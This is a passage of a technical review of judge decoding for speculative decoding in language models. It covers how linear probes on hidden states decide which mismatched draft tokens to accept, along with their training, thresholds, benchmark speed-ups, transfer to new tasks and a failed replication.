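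The choice of layer seems to matter less, as long as the layer is deep enough. Bachmann and colleagues tried several layers and found insignificant differences between the deep ones, while shallow ones were clearly worse. They chose the last layer for simplicity, taking the state just before the final normalisation step. Garipov and colleagues also used the last layer.

The last layer may not always be the best choice. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's whole answer was wrong. When the probes used a state from after the answer, the best layer was typically the 19th of 28 in the smallest Qwen3 model they tested, the 25th of 36 in the middle one and the 57th of 64 in the largest. The best layer also varied by subject. These results may not apply to single tokens, but checking other layers takes little storage. At 16-bit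 precision, the states for 130,000 mismatches take up about 1 gigabyte for one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model and 34 gigabytes for all 32 layers.

### The loss and its weights

A probe that reads both models' states has the form

$$p = \sigma(w_t \cdot h_t + w_d \cdot h_d + b),$$

where $h_t$ and $h_d$ are the target and draft models' states and $p$ is the estimated probability that the token is critical. For the smallest pair of Llama models this means 4,096 + 2,048 = 6,144 weights, plus $b$. Bachmann and colleagues' judge head reads only $h_t$ and gives the probability that the token is *acceptable*, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.

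Training looks for the weights that minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe gives a low probability to the label that turned out to be right. If errors are rare, a probe can achieve a low loss by giving every token a low probability of error. Bachmann and colleagues therefore count each error more heavily:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\alpha \, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log(1 - p_i)\big].$$

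Here $y_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, $N$ is the number of tokens, and $\alpha$ is the extra weight. They don't report the value of $\alpha$. With 20 correct tokens for each error, an $\alpha$ of 20 would give the two groups equal influence.

The weight changes what the output means. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the tokens with a particular hidden state are errors. The output that minimises the loss for those tokens is then

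$$p = \frac{\alpha \pi}{\alpha \pi + 1 - \pi}.$$

With $\alpha = 20$, this reaches 0.5 when $\pi$ is 1/21, or about 5%. Bachmann and colleagues accept a token if the probe rates it more likely acceptable than not, which with this weight would mean rejecting every token with more than about a 5% chance of being an error. The thresholds in Garipov and colleagues' speed tests mostly lie between 0.03 and 0.28, which suggests that they trained without class weights and used a low threshold to be cautious instead. For a well-fitted probe, the two approaches are nearly interchangeable, but their thresholds aren't directly comparable.

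### Why a linear probe

Bachmann and colleagues tried multilayer networks and shallow Transformers but found that a linear head worked best. Garipov and colleagues think a more complex model could be more accurate, but they chose logistic regression because it is easier to deploy, takes less time and memory to run, and needs less training data.

Larger networks would probably help little on hand-labelled data because there are so few tokens relative to the size of the hidden states. The judge head for Llama-3.1-405B has 16,384 weights, and TokenCourt has only about 30,000 tokens. A theorem by Thomas Cover implies that a flat boundary can almost certainly separate 30,000 randomly labelled points perfectly if they are in general position in 16,384 dimensions. Even a linear probe could therefore memorise random labels, and a larger network would have more freedom to do so.

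Both groups restrain the probe during training. Bachmann and colleagues stop early and use weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Garipov and colleagues add a penalty to the total loss over all examples:

$$\frac{1}{2C} \lVert w \rVert^2$$

They tried values of $C$ from 1 down to $10^{-9}$ and chose $10^{-4}$, so the penalty is 5,000 times the squared length of $w$. It is worth searching a similarly wide range when training such a probe, because common software defaults to $C = 1$.

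Mrykhin and Malykh's linear probe may have overfitted. They improved on it by inserting a few trained vectors into the model's input, which raised the AUROC on trivia questions from 0.755 to 0.868 with the largest Qwen3 model. But they trained the linear probe with $C = 1$ on at most 10,000 answers. On grade-school maths, its AUROC fell from 0.821 with the smallest model to 0.704 with the largest, which also has the longest hidden states. Overfitting would produce this pattern, although larger models also make fewer mistakes to learn from. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a weak baseline.

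Their method would be hard to use in judge decoding anyway. It usually worked best with the trained vectors at the beginning of the input, where they affect all later computation, including next-token predictions. The target model would therefore need one pass with the vectors for the probe and another without them for the standard check. A linear probe needs no extra pass and amounts to one more row in the output layer, which already has a row for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary.

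### Splitting the data by problem

A probe that can memorise its training data needs to be tested on problems outside that data. Tokens from one response are not independent examples, since their hidden states share information about the topic and the solution so far. Suppose 60% of the mismatches in the pencil problem are critical, compared with 20% overall. If researchers assign tokens to the training and test sets at random, some of the problem's mismatches will end up in both. The probe can then score well on the test set by predicting "critical" more often when the text is about pencils, but this won't help it with a new problem.

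There are about 17 mismatches per GSM8K problem, so if a fifth of the tokens were held out at random, nearly every test token would have others from the same problem in the training set. All the tokens of a response should therefore go into the same set. Keeping all the responses to a question together is safer still, because TokenCourt has two answers to each question and the AutoJudge hand-labelled set has three. Mining can also produce several versions of one solution that share most of their text.

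A small set split this way leaves little test data. If a team held out 50 of TokenCourt's 500 questions, it would have only 50 wrong answers to test on. If the probe caught the error in 45 of them, the true rate could be from about 79% to 96%. The team would also need separate questions for choosing the threshold, because choosing it on the test set makes the result look better than it is.

### Choosing the threshold

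Garipov and colleagues target 90% recall, but the usefulness of that target depends on how many harmless tokens the probe also rejects. Suppose the probe checks 1,000 mismatches from GSM8K, where about 20% of mismatches are critical, and raises a false alarm on 40% of the harmless ones. It would catch 180 of the 200 critical tokens and miss 20, and it would reject 320 of the 800 harmless tokens and keep 480.

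The second column repeats the calculation for a task in which only 5% of mismatches are critical:

| | 20% critical | 5% critical |
|---|---|---|
| Critical tokens caught | 180 | 45 |
| Critical tokens let through | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless tokens kept | 480 | 570 |
| Harmless tokens rejected | 320 | 380 |
| Share of kept tokens that are critical | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| Tokens per cycle, compared with the standard rule | 2.0 times | 2.4 times |
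| The same with a perfect probe | 5 times | 20 times |

The last two rows assume greedy decoding, drafts of unlimited length and a probe that accepts or rejects each mismatch independently. Under the standard rule, every mismatch ends the cycle. If the probe accepts a share $a$ of them, a cycle contains $1/(1-a)$ mismatches on average, including the one that ends it. In the first column $a$ is 0.5, so a cycle is twice as long as under the standard rule. A perfect probe would gain far more where critical tokens are rarer, but with 40% false alarms most of this advantage disappears.

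The 20 critical tokens that the probe accepts are more serious than they may seem at 4%. At 17 mismatches per problem, 1,000 mismatches come from about 59 problems, so the probe would accept a critical token in roughly one problem in three. The effect on accuracy should be smaller, because some tokens were labelled critical by chance and some of the changed answers were already wrong.

A false alarm rate of 40% is also slightly optimistic. If the probe's scores for critical and harmless tokens follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.82 implies a rate of about 50% at 90% recall, while a rate of 40% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.86. On the same assumption, raising the better probe's recall from 90% to 95% would reduce the critical tokens let through from 20 to 10, but it would also reduce the harmless tokens kept from 480 to about 365.

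### Combining the probe with the standard check

For each draft token, the target model's pass now gives two verdicts, one from the standard rule and one from the probe. Bachmann and colleagues combine them with a logical OR:

$$z = z_{\text{standard}} \lor z_{\text{judge}}$$

A token passes if either verdict is "accept", so the cycle ends at the first token that fails both checks. Here is how this might work in the pencil problem, if the target model would have opened with "Tom":

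| Draft token | Standard rule | Probe | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | reject | accept | accept | kept |
| x | accept | accept | accept | kept |
| 12 | accept | reject | accept | kept |
| = | accept | accept | accept | kept |
| 38 | reject | reject | reject | replaced by 36 |
| , | accept | accept | accept | discarded |

The cycle produces five tokens, "3 x 12 = 36". The standard rule alone would have produced only "Tom". The verdicts on "x", "12" and "=" remain valid after the probe overrides the rejection of "3", because the target model computed them with the draft's tokens, including "3", as context.

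The probe wrongly flags "12" as an error. Without the OR, the algorithm would reject the token and replace it with the target model's own choice, which would also be "12". The text would be the same but take another cycle to generate. Bachmann and colleagues saw such false alarms only occasionally, although they had tuned their probe to favour rejection in uncertain cases.

Garipov and colleagues get the same result by running the probe only at mismatches, where the standard rule would reject a token. False alarms at other tokens therefore have no effect, and only the recall and false alarm rate at mismatches matter. Both can be misleading when measured on a hand-labelled set in which most tokens are not mismatches.

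### Matching the features to their use

At 16-bit precision, hidden states computed in parallel can differ by up to 10% from those computed one token at a time. This creates a mismatch between training and use if the probe is trained on hidden states saved while mining labels. During mining, the target model generates continuations one token at a time, and the draft model processes them in parallel. In use, the draft model generates the tokens and the target model processes them in parallel, so both halves of the probe's input are computed differently than in training.

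When the threshold is low, a small shift in a token's score can change whether the probe rejects it. If the threshold is 0.09, a token that scores 0.08 on the training states might score 0.10 on the states computed in use, and the probe would then reject it. Random shifts make the ranking slightly less accurate. A consistent shift in one direction would be worse, because a threshold that catches 90% of critical tokens in the training data could catch noticeably fewer in use.

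Garipov and colleagues' practical remedy is to run the target model once more over the mined text, in parallel and with the draft tokens in place, and to train the probe on these states alone. Leaving out the draft model's states barely lowers AUROC and removes the other half of the problem. Running both models at 32-bit precision also works but doubles the memory they need. Hand-labelled answers are easier to handle because the text is already complete, so the target model can process it in parallel from the start.

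Compressing a model by rounding its weights also changes its hidden states. Bachmann and colleagues ran their target models at 8-bit precision to fit them on the available hardware. It is safest to compute the training states and choose the threshold with the same compressed model and software that will run the probe.

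## Testing the probe in use and on new tasks

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks individual mismatches, but users of judge decoding care about whether the final answers are right and how long they take. Suppose a probe lets through 20 critical tokens in 100 problems. These could make up to 20 answers wrong if each token falls in a different problem, but at most five if they all fall in the same five problems. The AUROC could be the same in both cases.

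Accepted mismatches also add up over a long response, because the target model may accept later tokens that continue a line of reasoning it would never have started. *Approximate Speculative Decoding* (2026) therefore limits the number of accepted mismatches, both within one draft and over the whole response.

### Plotting accuracy against accepted tokens

The usual test runs the whole system on a benchmark at several thresholds and plots final accuracy against accepted tokens per cycle. The strictest threshold rejects every mismatch, which gives standard speculative decoding and the target model's accuracy. The loosest accepts every draft token and gives the draft model's accuracy. The top-K curve has the same endpoints, so the probe improves on top-K only if its curve is higher between them.

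A probe also has to beat a simple baseline that the papers don't include, which is to send a random share of the problems to the draft model alone. This loses some accuracy but saves time. If the target model scores 93% and the draft model 82.5%, sending a fifth of the problems to the draft model lowers accuracy by about 2.1 points and saves at most a fifth of the time, for a speed-up of at most 1.25 times.

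The number of accepted tokens per cycle doesn't depend on hardware, but it doesn't measure speed, because longer drafts take longer to generate. Suppose a pass of the target model takes 30 milliseconds and each draft token takes 2. A cycle that drafts 10 tokens and accepts 6 takes 50 milliseconds, which is 120 accepted tokens per second. A cycle that drafts 25 and accepts 20 takes 80 milliseconds, which is 250 per second. The number of accepted tokens per cycle more than triples, but the speed only about doubles.

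The number of tokens accepted per cycle also depends on the maximum draft length, the benchmark and the prompt, so it can be compared only within a paper. With Llama-3.1-8B drafting for the 70-billion-parameter version, standard speculative decoding accepted 6.4 tokens per cycle in tests by Bachmann and colleagues, 13.4 in tests by Sun and colleagues, and roughly 20 in tests by Garipov and colleagues, who allowed drafts of 64 tokens.

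### The hand-labelled judge

Bachmann and colleagues measured speed in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is easy to use but slow, and in gpt-fast, an optimised framework. The speeds in this table are relative to the target model generating alone.

| Draft and target | Method | Accepted tokens per cycle | Hugging Face | gpt-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 70B | standard | 6.4 | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
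| 8B, 70B | judge | 18.8 | 2 times | 3 times |
| 8B, 405B | standard | 6.3 | 5.3 times | 1.78 times |
| 8B, 405B | judge | 19.7 | 9.7 times | 3.9 times |

The paper's headline figure, a ninefold speed-up, is the 9.7 in the last row. Standard speculative decoding accounts for more than half of it, and the probe multiplies the speed by a further 1.8. In gpt-fast the probe has a larger effect, raising the speed by a factor of 2.2, from 59 to 129 tokens per second. Doubling the speed of an already accelerated system is a very good result, though the probe's own gain is far less than ninefold.

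The gain also depends on how much slower the target model is than the draft model. With the 70-billion-parameter target in Hugging Face, the difference is small, so long drafts help less. EAGLE-2 was faster than the judge there, at 3.3 times the speed of the target alone. In gpt-fast the judge was faster, at 3 times compared with 1.9 for EAGLE-2.

With drafts of 25 tokens, accuracy stayed almost the same as the target model's on all five benchmarks. The top-K rule hardly improved on the draft model, even with K = 5. Two of the benchmarks, ARC and MMLU, are multiple-choice tests with very short answers, so the judge had few chances to accept a mistake, and some of the training questions also came from ARC. GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, provide stronger evidence. Bachmann and colleagues used a single threshold of 0.5 for the judge, so it is hard to tell how close that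 setting is to a sharp fall in accuracy.

Accuracy benchmarks also miss some kinds of damage. Bachmann and colleagues warn that if the draft model has safety problems, the judge could accept harmful text that the target model would never have written. They saw no such cases but did not investigate thoroughly.

### AutoJudge and its twofold speed-up

On GSM8K, with eight worked examples in the prompt, AutoJudge accepted over 40 tokens per cycle with the 8B and 70B Llama models, about twice as many as standard speculative decoding, and accuracy fell by no more than a point. On LiveCodeBench it accepted over 22 tokens per cycle, again about twice as many, and the share of tasks solved fell by about two points. Two points can be a lot there, since the 8B target model in the SelfJudge experiments solved only 8.6% of the tasks. On both benchmarks, AutoJudge's curve was well above the top-K curve.

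Garipov and colleagues also report in their abstract that decoding on GSM8K with the 70B target is about twice as fast and loses at most one point of accuracy. Whether that holds depends on the baseline. The table shows timings in vLLM for the 8B and 70B pair. The reference accuracy is the score at the most cautious threshold for Garipov and colleagues, and the score of standard speculative decoding for Sun and colleagues, who reran AutoJudge.

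| Test | Reference accuracy | Accuracy with the probe | Speed relative to standard speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garipov and colleagues, 32-token drafts for both methods | 92.0% | 91.9% | 1.98 times |
| | | 89.9% | 2.64 times |
| Garipov and colleagues, best draft length for each method | 92.0% | 91.9% | 1.11 times |
| | | 89.9% | 1.49 times |
| Garipov and colleagues, target model partly in ordinary memory | 95.4% | 94.8% | 1.31 times |
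| | | 90.4% | 1.98 times |
| Sun and colleagues | 93.0% | 92.1% | 1.28 times |
| | | 90.0% | 1.45 times |

In both of the first two tests, AutoJudge generates 80.6 tokens per second at 91.9% accuracy and 107.4 at 89.9%. The tests differ only in the baseline. Standard speculative decoding generates 40.6 tokens per second with 32-token drafts, because it discards most of each draft, and 72.3 with 8-token drafts. Since nobody would run standard decoding with 32-token drafts, the 8-token baseline is the sensible comparison. Against that baseline, AutoJudge is 11% faster with almost no loss of accuracy, instead of twice as fast, and about 50% faster with a two-point loss.

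The system is twice as fast as a tuned baseline only when the target model is too big for the graphics card and part of it has to be kept in ordinary memory. Each pass is then so slow that long drafts are worthwhile. Even so, the system produces only 2.4 tokens per second, and doubling the speed lowers accuracy by five points.

Sun and colleagues' rerun agrees fairly well with the tuned figures, which makes those figures more believable. They also measured the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy, at 82.5%, so the probe can be compared with sending problems to that model at random. For a loss of 0.9 points, random choice would give a speed-up of at most 1.1, while the probe gives 1.28. For a loss of three points, random choice would give at most 1.41 and the probe gives 1.45. The probe is clearly useful at cautious thresholds and much less obviously so at loose ones, although the draft model's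 running time would make random choice somewhat slower than these limits.

The other pairs gained less. With the 1B and 8B models and tuned drafts, a speed-up of 1.14 lowered accuracy by about three points. Running part of GSM8K on this pair used 37 kilojoules with AutoJudge and 43 with standard speculative decoding. Adding the probe to EAGLE-2 also gave a speed-up of 1.14, but lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

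With the 8B and 405B models, AutoJudge sped up generation by a factor of 1.16, while accuracy fell from 96.1% to 93.4%. Bachmann and colleagues had reported a speedup of 2.2 with almost no loss of accuracy with the same models. Both groups used eight H100 cards and 8-bit precision, and their baselines were similar, at 50 and 59 tokens per second. The software, test prompts and training labels all differed, so it isn't clear which of them accounts for the gap.

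The top-K rule may also be too weak a baseline. For GSM8K, Garipov and colleagues tried a hand-written rule that rejects any mismatch containing a number, an operator or a common variable name, and accepts other mismatches if they are among the target model's 128 most likely tokens. It reached 80.4% accuracy with 15.5 accepted tokens per cycle, while AutoJudge reached 81.0% with 15.3. With a looser limit of 1,024 tokens, AutoJudge's lead grew to about three points, and both methods accepted 22.3 tokens per cycle. So the labels help, but in the cautious range, where people would want to run the system, they add very little to a rule that can be written in a few minutes.

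### Measurement noise

Many of these comparisons depend on differences of one or two percentage points in accuracy, and the test sets are often too small to measure such differences reliably. On GSM8K's 1,319 or so test problems, an accuracy of 92% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. Sun and colleagues used 400 of those problems to plot their accuracy curves, which gives a margin of about 3 points. They used only 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning, which gives a margin of up to 10 points.

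Comparing two methods on the same problems is more precise, because most answers don't change. Suppose the probe turns 40 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right on the full GSM8K test set. The net loss is 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.6, so it is probably real. With 400 problems and the same rates of change, the standard error would be 1.1 points and the loss could easily be luck. Readers could do this calculation if papers printed the two counts next to each accuracy.

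In the vLLM test on 132 GSM8K problems, changing only the draft length shifted even the baseline's accuracy by up to 1.5 points. The effect would probably be smaller on the full test set, but a fair speed comparison requires different draft lengths for the two methods, so every such comparison includes this noise. Garipov and colleagues therefore measured accuracy in the slower Hugging Face library and used vLLM only for speed. As a result, the accuracy and speed in a single row of their tables come from different runs.

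They acknowledge a separate bias in their speeds. They tried 15 draft lengths between 6 and 64 tokens and reported the fastest, so the table is more likely to include lucky measurements. They did this for both methods, so the bias should partly cancel when the two are compared.

### Moving a probe to another task

Bachmann and colleagues tested transfer by removing all the programming examples from their training data. The judge trained without them scored 80.4% on HumanEval, compared with 86.6% for the judge trained on all the data and 71.3% for the draft model. Removing the examples therefore lost about ten of HumanEval's 164 tasks. The judge kept about 60% of the advantage over the draft model, which suggests that what it learned about correctness from other kinds of examples partly transfers to code. They don't report how many tokens the judge accepted in this test, or how the top-K rule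 would have scored with the same number of accepted tokens.

Garipov and colleagues tested their GSM8K probes on LiveCodeBench and their LiveCodeBench probes on GSM8K, using the 1B and 8B models. Each did much worse than the probe trained for that task. The researchers' explanation is that the GSM8K probe's training data probably contained no Python code, and the LiveCodeBench probe's contained no worked arithmetic.

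The same group then tested the GSM8K probe on a much closer task, the hardest problems in MATH. It still accepted more tokens than standard speculative decoding, but at most thresholds the trade-off was worse than with the top-K rule. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern on the hardest problems in MATH-500, with both pairs of Llama models. The GSM8K probe fell to about the level of the top-K rule, while their own rule, which needs no training, held up better. The result on hard maths is fairly convincing because two groups found it. Sun and colleagues' MMLU-Pro results look similar, but they are weak evidence because they come from only 100 questions.

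Garipov and colleagues tested AutoJudge on long prompts by putting 250 unrelated GSM8K questions before the one the model had to answer, which made prompts of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens. AutoJudge was more accurate than the top-K rule at a similar number of accepted tokens. Their paper is inconsistent about the training data. In one passage they describe a probe trained on hidden states from these long prompts, and in another they conclude that a probe trained on ordinary prompts generalises to long ones. Only the second would test transfer. Either way, the model wrote a short solution to a grade-school problem, so the result may not apply to long chains of reasoning, where mistakes have more time to add up.

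### Harder benchmarks

*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding*, a review from July 2026, contains the broadest test of AutoJudge so far. The review argues that easy benchmarks such as GSM8K hide the damage that relaxed acceptance rules do. It trains one probe on mined labels from GSM8K and LiveCodeBench and tests it on four other benchmarks: 500 problems from MATH, the 378 programming tasks in MBPP+, 220 questions on regional knowledge in many languages from INCLUDE, and 200 tool-use tasks from BFCL. The draft model is the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and the target is the 72-billion-parameter version. Each table cell gives accepted tokens per cycle and accuracy.

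| | MATH | MBPP+ | INCLUDE | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 8.0, 76.5% | 5.5, 75.8% | 3.4, 68.2% | 8.7, 88.2% |
| AutoJudge, most cautious | 9.2, 85.8% | 5.9, 76.2% | 4.1, 60.5% | 8.8, 84.5% |
| AutoJudge, loosest | 10.8, 65.2% | 8.3, 60.6% | 9.1, 38.6% | 9.7, 47.0% |

The authors conclude that AutoJudge has the best trade-off of the methods they group with it, but that its weakness is stability. It beats the target model by nine points on MATH but loses eight points on INCLUDE at the most cautious threshold, where it gains less than one extra token per cycle.

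The probe is unlikely to have caused the nine-point gain. It can only accept more tokens from a model about 150 times smaller than the target. A few of those tokens might improve an answer by luck, but 45 extra correct answers out of 500 is too many to explain that way. More likely, the AutoJudge runs differed from the baseline in some other way, such as the prompt or the sampling settings. On MATH, the spread between repeated runs was 0.2 to 0.4 points for AutoJudge and 1.5 for the standard rule, which suggests that the AutoJudge runs used less random sampling. Running the AutoJudge code with a threshold that rejects every mismatch would show whether the probe caused the gain.

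The results with Llama models were weaker. With the 1B and 8B pair, the most cautious setting scored 77.0% on MATH, three points above the standard rule, but accuracy on BFCL fell from 80.5% to 53.0%. According to the review, part of the reason may be that the labels came from text written by the Qwen target model. Lenience, a much simpler method that needs no training, did as well on MATH. It raises the acceptance probability from $p/q$ to $p/(\ell q)$ for some $\ell$ below 1. With $\ell = 0.6$, it scored 79.2% on MATH with 8.5 accepted tokens per cycle, compared with 8.6 for the probe. It scored 80.0% on BFCL.

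Accepting more tokens increased speed little or not at all in these tests. With the Qwen models, the system produced 4.6 to 4.7 tokens per second at every threshold, the same as with the standard rule, although accepted tokens on MATH rose by up to 36%. With the Llama models, accepted tokens on MATH rose by up to 49%, but speed rose by less than 10%. The vLLM timings show that a better implementation can produce larger speedups, but a paper that reports only accepted tokens doesn't establish whether the system ran faster.

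### Mostly maths or mostly code

To find out whether the training data explained the uneven results, the review trained five more probes on different mixtures of the maths and programming labels. The table averages each probe's results across four thresholds.

| Maths to code | MATH | MBPP+ | INCLUDE | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:1 | 8.6, 83.1% | 5.8, 76.7% | 3.9, 63.0% | 8.9, 88.0% |
| 7:3 | 9.7, 74.0% | 6.7, 69.8% | 6.5, 59.1% | 9.4, 77.4% |
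| 5:5 | 9.7, 74.6% | 7.6, 60.1% | 7.1, 47.5% | 9.5, 77.0% |
| 3:7 | 9.7, 73.4% | 6.7, 71.6% | 7.0, 50.9% | 9.5, 82.5% |
| 1:9 | 10.6, 64.5% | 8.3, 57.9% | 8.9, 43.5% | 9.9, 63.0% |

The probe trained mostly on maths was more accurate than the one trained mostly on code in every test, including the programming tasks in MBPP+. This appears to contradict the view that a probe needs labels from its own task. The paper concludes that the quality of the supervision matters most, and that adding programming labels doesn't help with programming.

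But the 9:1 probe also accepted the fewest tokens on every benchmark. On MBPP+ it accepted 5.8 per cycle, barely more than the standard rule's 5.5, so it could do little harm. Changing its threshold seems to have had almost no effect. The four thresholds ranged from the 20th to the 80th percentile of each probe's validation scores, which should take a probe from cautious to permissive. Going from cautious to permissive added between one and six accepted tokens per cycle for the other four probes, but never changed the number by more than 0.3 for the 9:1 probe.

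It is fairer to compare the probes at settings where they accept about the same number of tokens. On MBPP+, the other four probes each have one setting that accepts between 6.2 and 6.6 tokens per cycle, with accuracies between 69% and 72%. In the range where the 9:1 probe operates, the 3:7 probe has a setting that accepts slightly more tokens (5.9 per cycle) with slightly higher accuracy (77.8%). So the mixture mainly changed how many tokens each threshold accepted, and there is little sign that it changed how well the probes separate good code tokens from bad ones.

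Maths labels gave no advantage in the same check on MATH either. At about 10 accepted tokens per cycle, the 3:7 probe scored 78.4% and the 7:3 probe scored 68.2%.

These are single runs, and some look very noisy. The 9:1 probe's accuracy on INCLUDE was 56%, 66%, 60% and 70% at the four thresholds, while the number of accepted tokens barely changed. The 1:9 probe's accuracy on MATH rose from 52.8% to 68.0% when its threshold was loosened from the 60th to the 80th percentile. At the 80th percentile, it accepted 10.99 tokens per cycle. No figure for this pair exceeds 11, which suggests that 11 was the maximum and that the text therefore came almost entirely from the draft model. The review doesn't list the draft model's own accuracy, which is needed to tell whether 68% is even possible.

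### Are the labels task-specific?

*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* is therefore weak evidence against task-specific labels, but better evidence that a threshold doesn't transfer between tasks. A threshold that is safe on one benchmark can be unsafe on another, as the fall on BFCL with the Llama models shows. This is easy to fix, because choosing a new threshold takes a few hundred problems with known answers and no token labels.

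On hard maths, both groups varied the threshold and still found the GSM8K probe no better than the top-K rule, so its ranking of tokens had become worse even though only the difficulty of the problems had changed. One possible reason is that most critical tokens in grade-school problems are numbers, while more of those in harder problems are choices of method, which the probe has rarely seen. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to check by mining labels on MATH and comparing the critical tokens with those from GSM8K.

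*Margins, Not Windows* (2026) says the main limitation of trained judges is that they transfer poorly to new datasets and tasks, and the evidence from hard maths supports that. Some ability does transfer, since Bachmann and colleagues' judge stayed well above the draft model on code, which it had not been trained for. But judge decoding can instead use a rule that needs no training, such as top-K or lenience, and a probe that has lost most of its advantage over these rules is no longer worth running. Anyone moving a probe to a new task should first plot its curve against both rules on a sample from that task, and mine new labels if the probe isn't clearly better.

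## The attempt to reproduce the hand-labelled probe

Bachmann and colleagues trained a probe, which they called a judge, on the hand-labelled TokenCourt dataset. It kept almost all of the target model's accuracy and did much better than the top-K rule. Garipov and colleagues later labelled a smaller set by hand, following the published description as closely as they could, but the probe they trained on it did substantially worse than top-K.

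They tested the reproduced probe on GSM8K, with the 1B Llama model drafting for the 8B model. It accepted fewer tokens than the top-K rule and lost more accuracy. It also did worse than their probe trained on mined labels. They plot the result but give no figures in the text, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

A probe can do worse than top-K and still have learned something, because top-K is better than guessing. Top-K uses the target model's own ranking of the draft token, which a probe has to infer from the hidden state. Garipov and colleagues don't report the probe's AUROC on hand-labelled responses held out from training, so it's hard to tell whether the probe never learned the labels or learned them but they were little use on GSM8K.

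### What is publicly available

Bachmann and colleagues presented their work in a talk at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, but have not published TokenCourt or the code. The paper gives the learning rate (0.0001), weight decay (0.1) and batch size (128), but not the questions, the labelling instructions, the extra weight on errors or when training stopped.

Yoon and colleagues ran into the same obstacle and used AutoJudge as their baseline instead. Sun and colleagues and *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* also test AutoJudge rather than the original judge. No release appears to have followed, and nobody else seems to have published a replication, so the appendix by Garipov and colleagues appears to be the only outside test of a hand-labelled judge. Their code is public, but they don't say whether it includes the 501 labelled responses.

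### Three explanations from the AutoJudge team

Garipov and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failure. Annotators may treat borderline cases inconsistently, they make mistakes when labelling hundreds of responses, and they may overlook how a token interacts with the ones that follow. The mining search instead tests tokens in combination, much as they occur in use.

All three explanations are plausible, but they apply to TokenCourt as well. TokenCourt also labelled hundreds of answers by hand and didn't test combinations of tokens. The explanations might account for hand labels doing worse than mined ones, but not for one hand-labelled probe succeeding and the other failing, unless the later set's labels were much worse. Neither group measured label quality.

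Random mistakes are also less harmful than they sound. Suppose annotators miss a share $f$ of the real errors and wrongly mark a share $g$ of the correct tokens. If a share $\pi$ of the tokens with a given hidden state are errors, the share that annotators mark is

$$g + (1 - f - g)\,\pi.$$

This rises with $\pi$ as long as $f + g$ is below 1, so with enough data a probe would still rank the tokens correctly. With little data, labelling mistakes matter a great deal. Consistent mistakes are worse, because more data doesn't remove them. If an annotator checks every sum but rarely questions the choice of method, a probe trained on those labels will learn to detect arithmetic errors but miss most errors in the choice of method.

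The interaction between tokens could explain both parts of the result. If annotators mark a false product that the target model would have corrected, the probe learns to accept too few tokens. If they leave the word "so" unmarked where it cuts off a correction, the probe learns to accept it, and the answer goes wrong. But Bachmann and colleagues' labels presumably had the same problems, and their judge lost almost no accuracy.

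### What else was different

The experiment changed many things at once. The last column gives the likely effect on the later probe, compared with the original judge.

| | Bachmann and colleagues | Garipov and colleagues | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 70B and 405B | 8B | worse |
| Draft model | 8B | 1B | larger loss of accuracy |
| Amount of data | 500 questions, 1,000 answers | 167 questions, 501 answers | worse |
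| Answers | one correct and one wrong per question, with corrections | three per question, no corrections mentioned | probably worse |
| Instruction | mark the mistake | mark tokens that lead to a wrong final answer | unclear |
| Questions and annotators | their own selection and labelling | their own selection and labelling | unclear |
| Training | extra weight on errors, early stopping | settings from the work on mined labels | slightly worse, if anything |
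| Comparison with top-K | accuracy at one threshold | accuracy against accepted tokens | harder test |
| Test on GSM8K after training on ARC and Alpaca | yes, with some new questions | yes | little or none |
| Who ran the test | the method's authors | authors of a rival method | worse |

Most of these differences would make the later probe look worse, so a poor result was fairly likely even if the original claim is right.

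Bachmann and colleagues warned that the target model must be large enough to judge accurately, that speed-ups are harder to achieve with a target like Llama-8B, and that the draft model must also be good. The replication used a smaller model in both roles.

The target model's small size can't be the whole explanation, though. Garipov and colleagues used the same pair of models and trained a probe on mined labels. Their probe clearly beat top-K on GSM8K, so the 8B model's hidden states contain enough information for a probe to do this. With a small target, a probe may still need more labels, or labels that fit the task better, to find that information.

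With the small draft model, each mistake can lower accuracy more. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the 8B model was only about 10 points less accurate on GSM8K than the 70B model, so a judge that accepted everything would lose no more than that. With the 1B draft model, the mined-label probe scored about 84% at a cautious threshold and 57.8% at a loose one, so the possible loss is at least 26 points. This makes it harder to preserve the target model's accuracy, but it doesn't explain why the probe did worse than the top-K rule, which used the same draft model.

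Garipov and colleagues don't say how many tokens they marked as errors. If the 1B model failed on half of the questions, the 8B model on a quarter and the 70B model on a tenth, there would be about 140 faulty responses. With three marked tokens in each, that would make about 430 errors, while TokenCourt has an estimated 1,430. The 8B model's hidden state is only a quarter as long as the 405B model's, so its probe has fewer weights to learn, which partly makes up for the shortage of errors.

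The programming results suggest that a small set of labels can be enough if they come from the right task. On LiveCodeBench, the same group trained on about 1,350 critical tokens at a time, and the probe's curve was well above the top-K curve. Those labels all fell on mismatches in programming tasks, which is where the probe had to work, while most of the hand labels probably didn't fall on mismatches.

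The 1B model, the weakest of the three, probably made most of the errors in the later set. With the failure rates assumed above, it would have written almost 60% of the faulty responses but only a third of all responses. A probe could then lower its training loss by recognising the 1B model's style.

That would be a particularly bad shortcut here, because the 1B model is also the draft model. The probe would tend to reject the draft model's tokens whether or not they were wrong, so it would accept fewer of them without protecting accuracy. This explanation fits the reported result, but nobody has tested it. A simple test would be to compare the probe's scores for *correct* tokens from the 1B and 70B models. If it rates the 1B model's tokens as much more likely to be errors, it has learned style.

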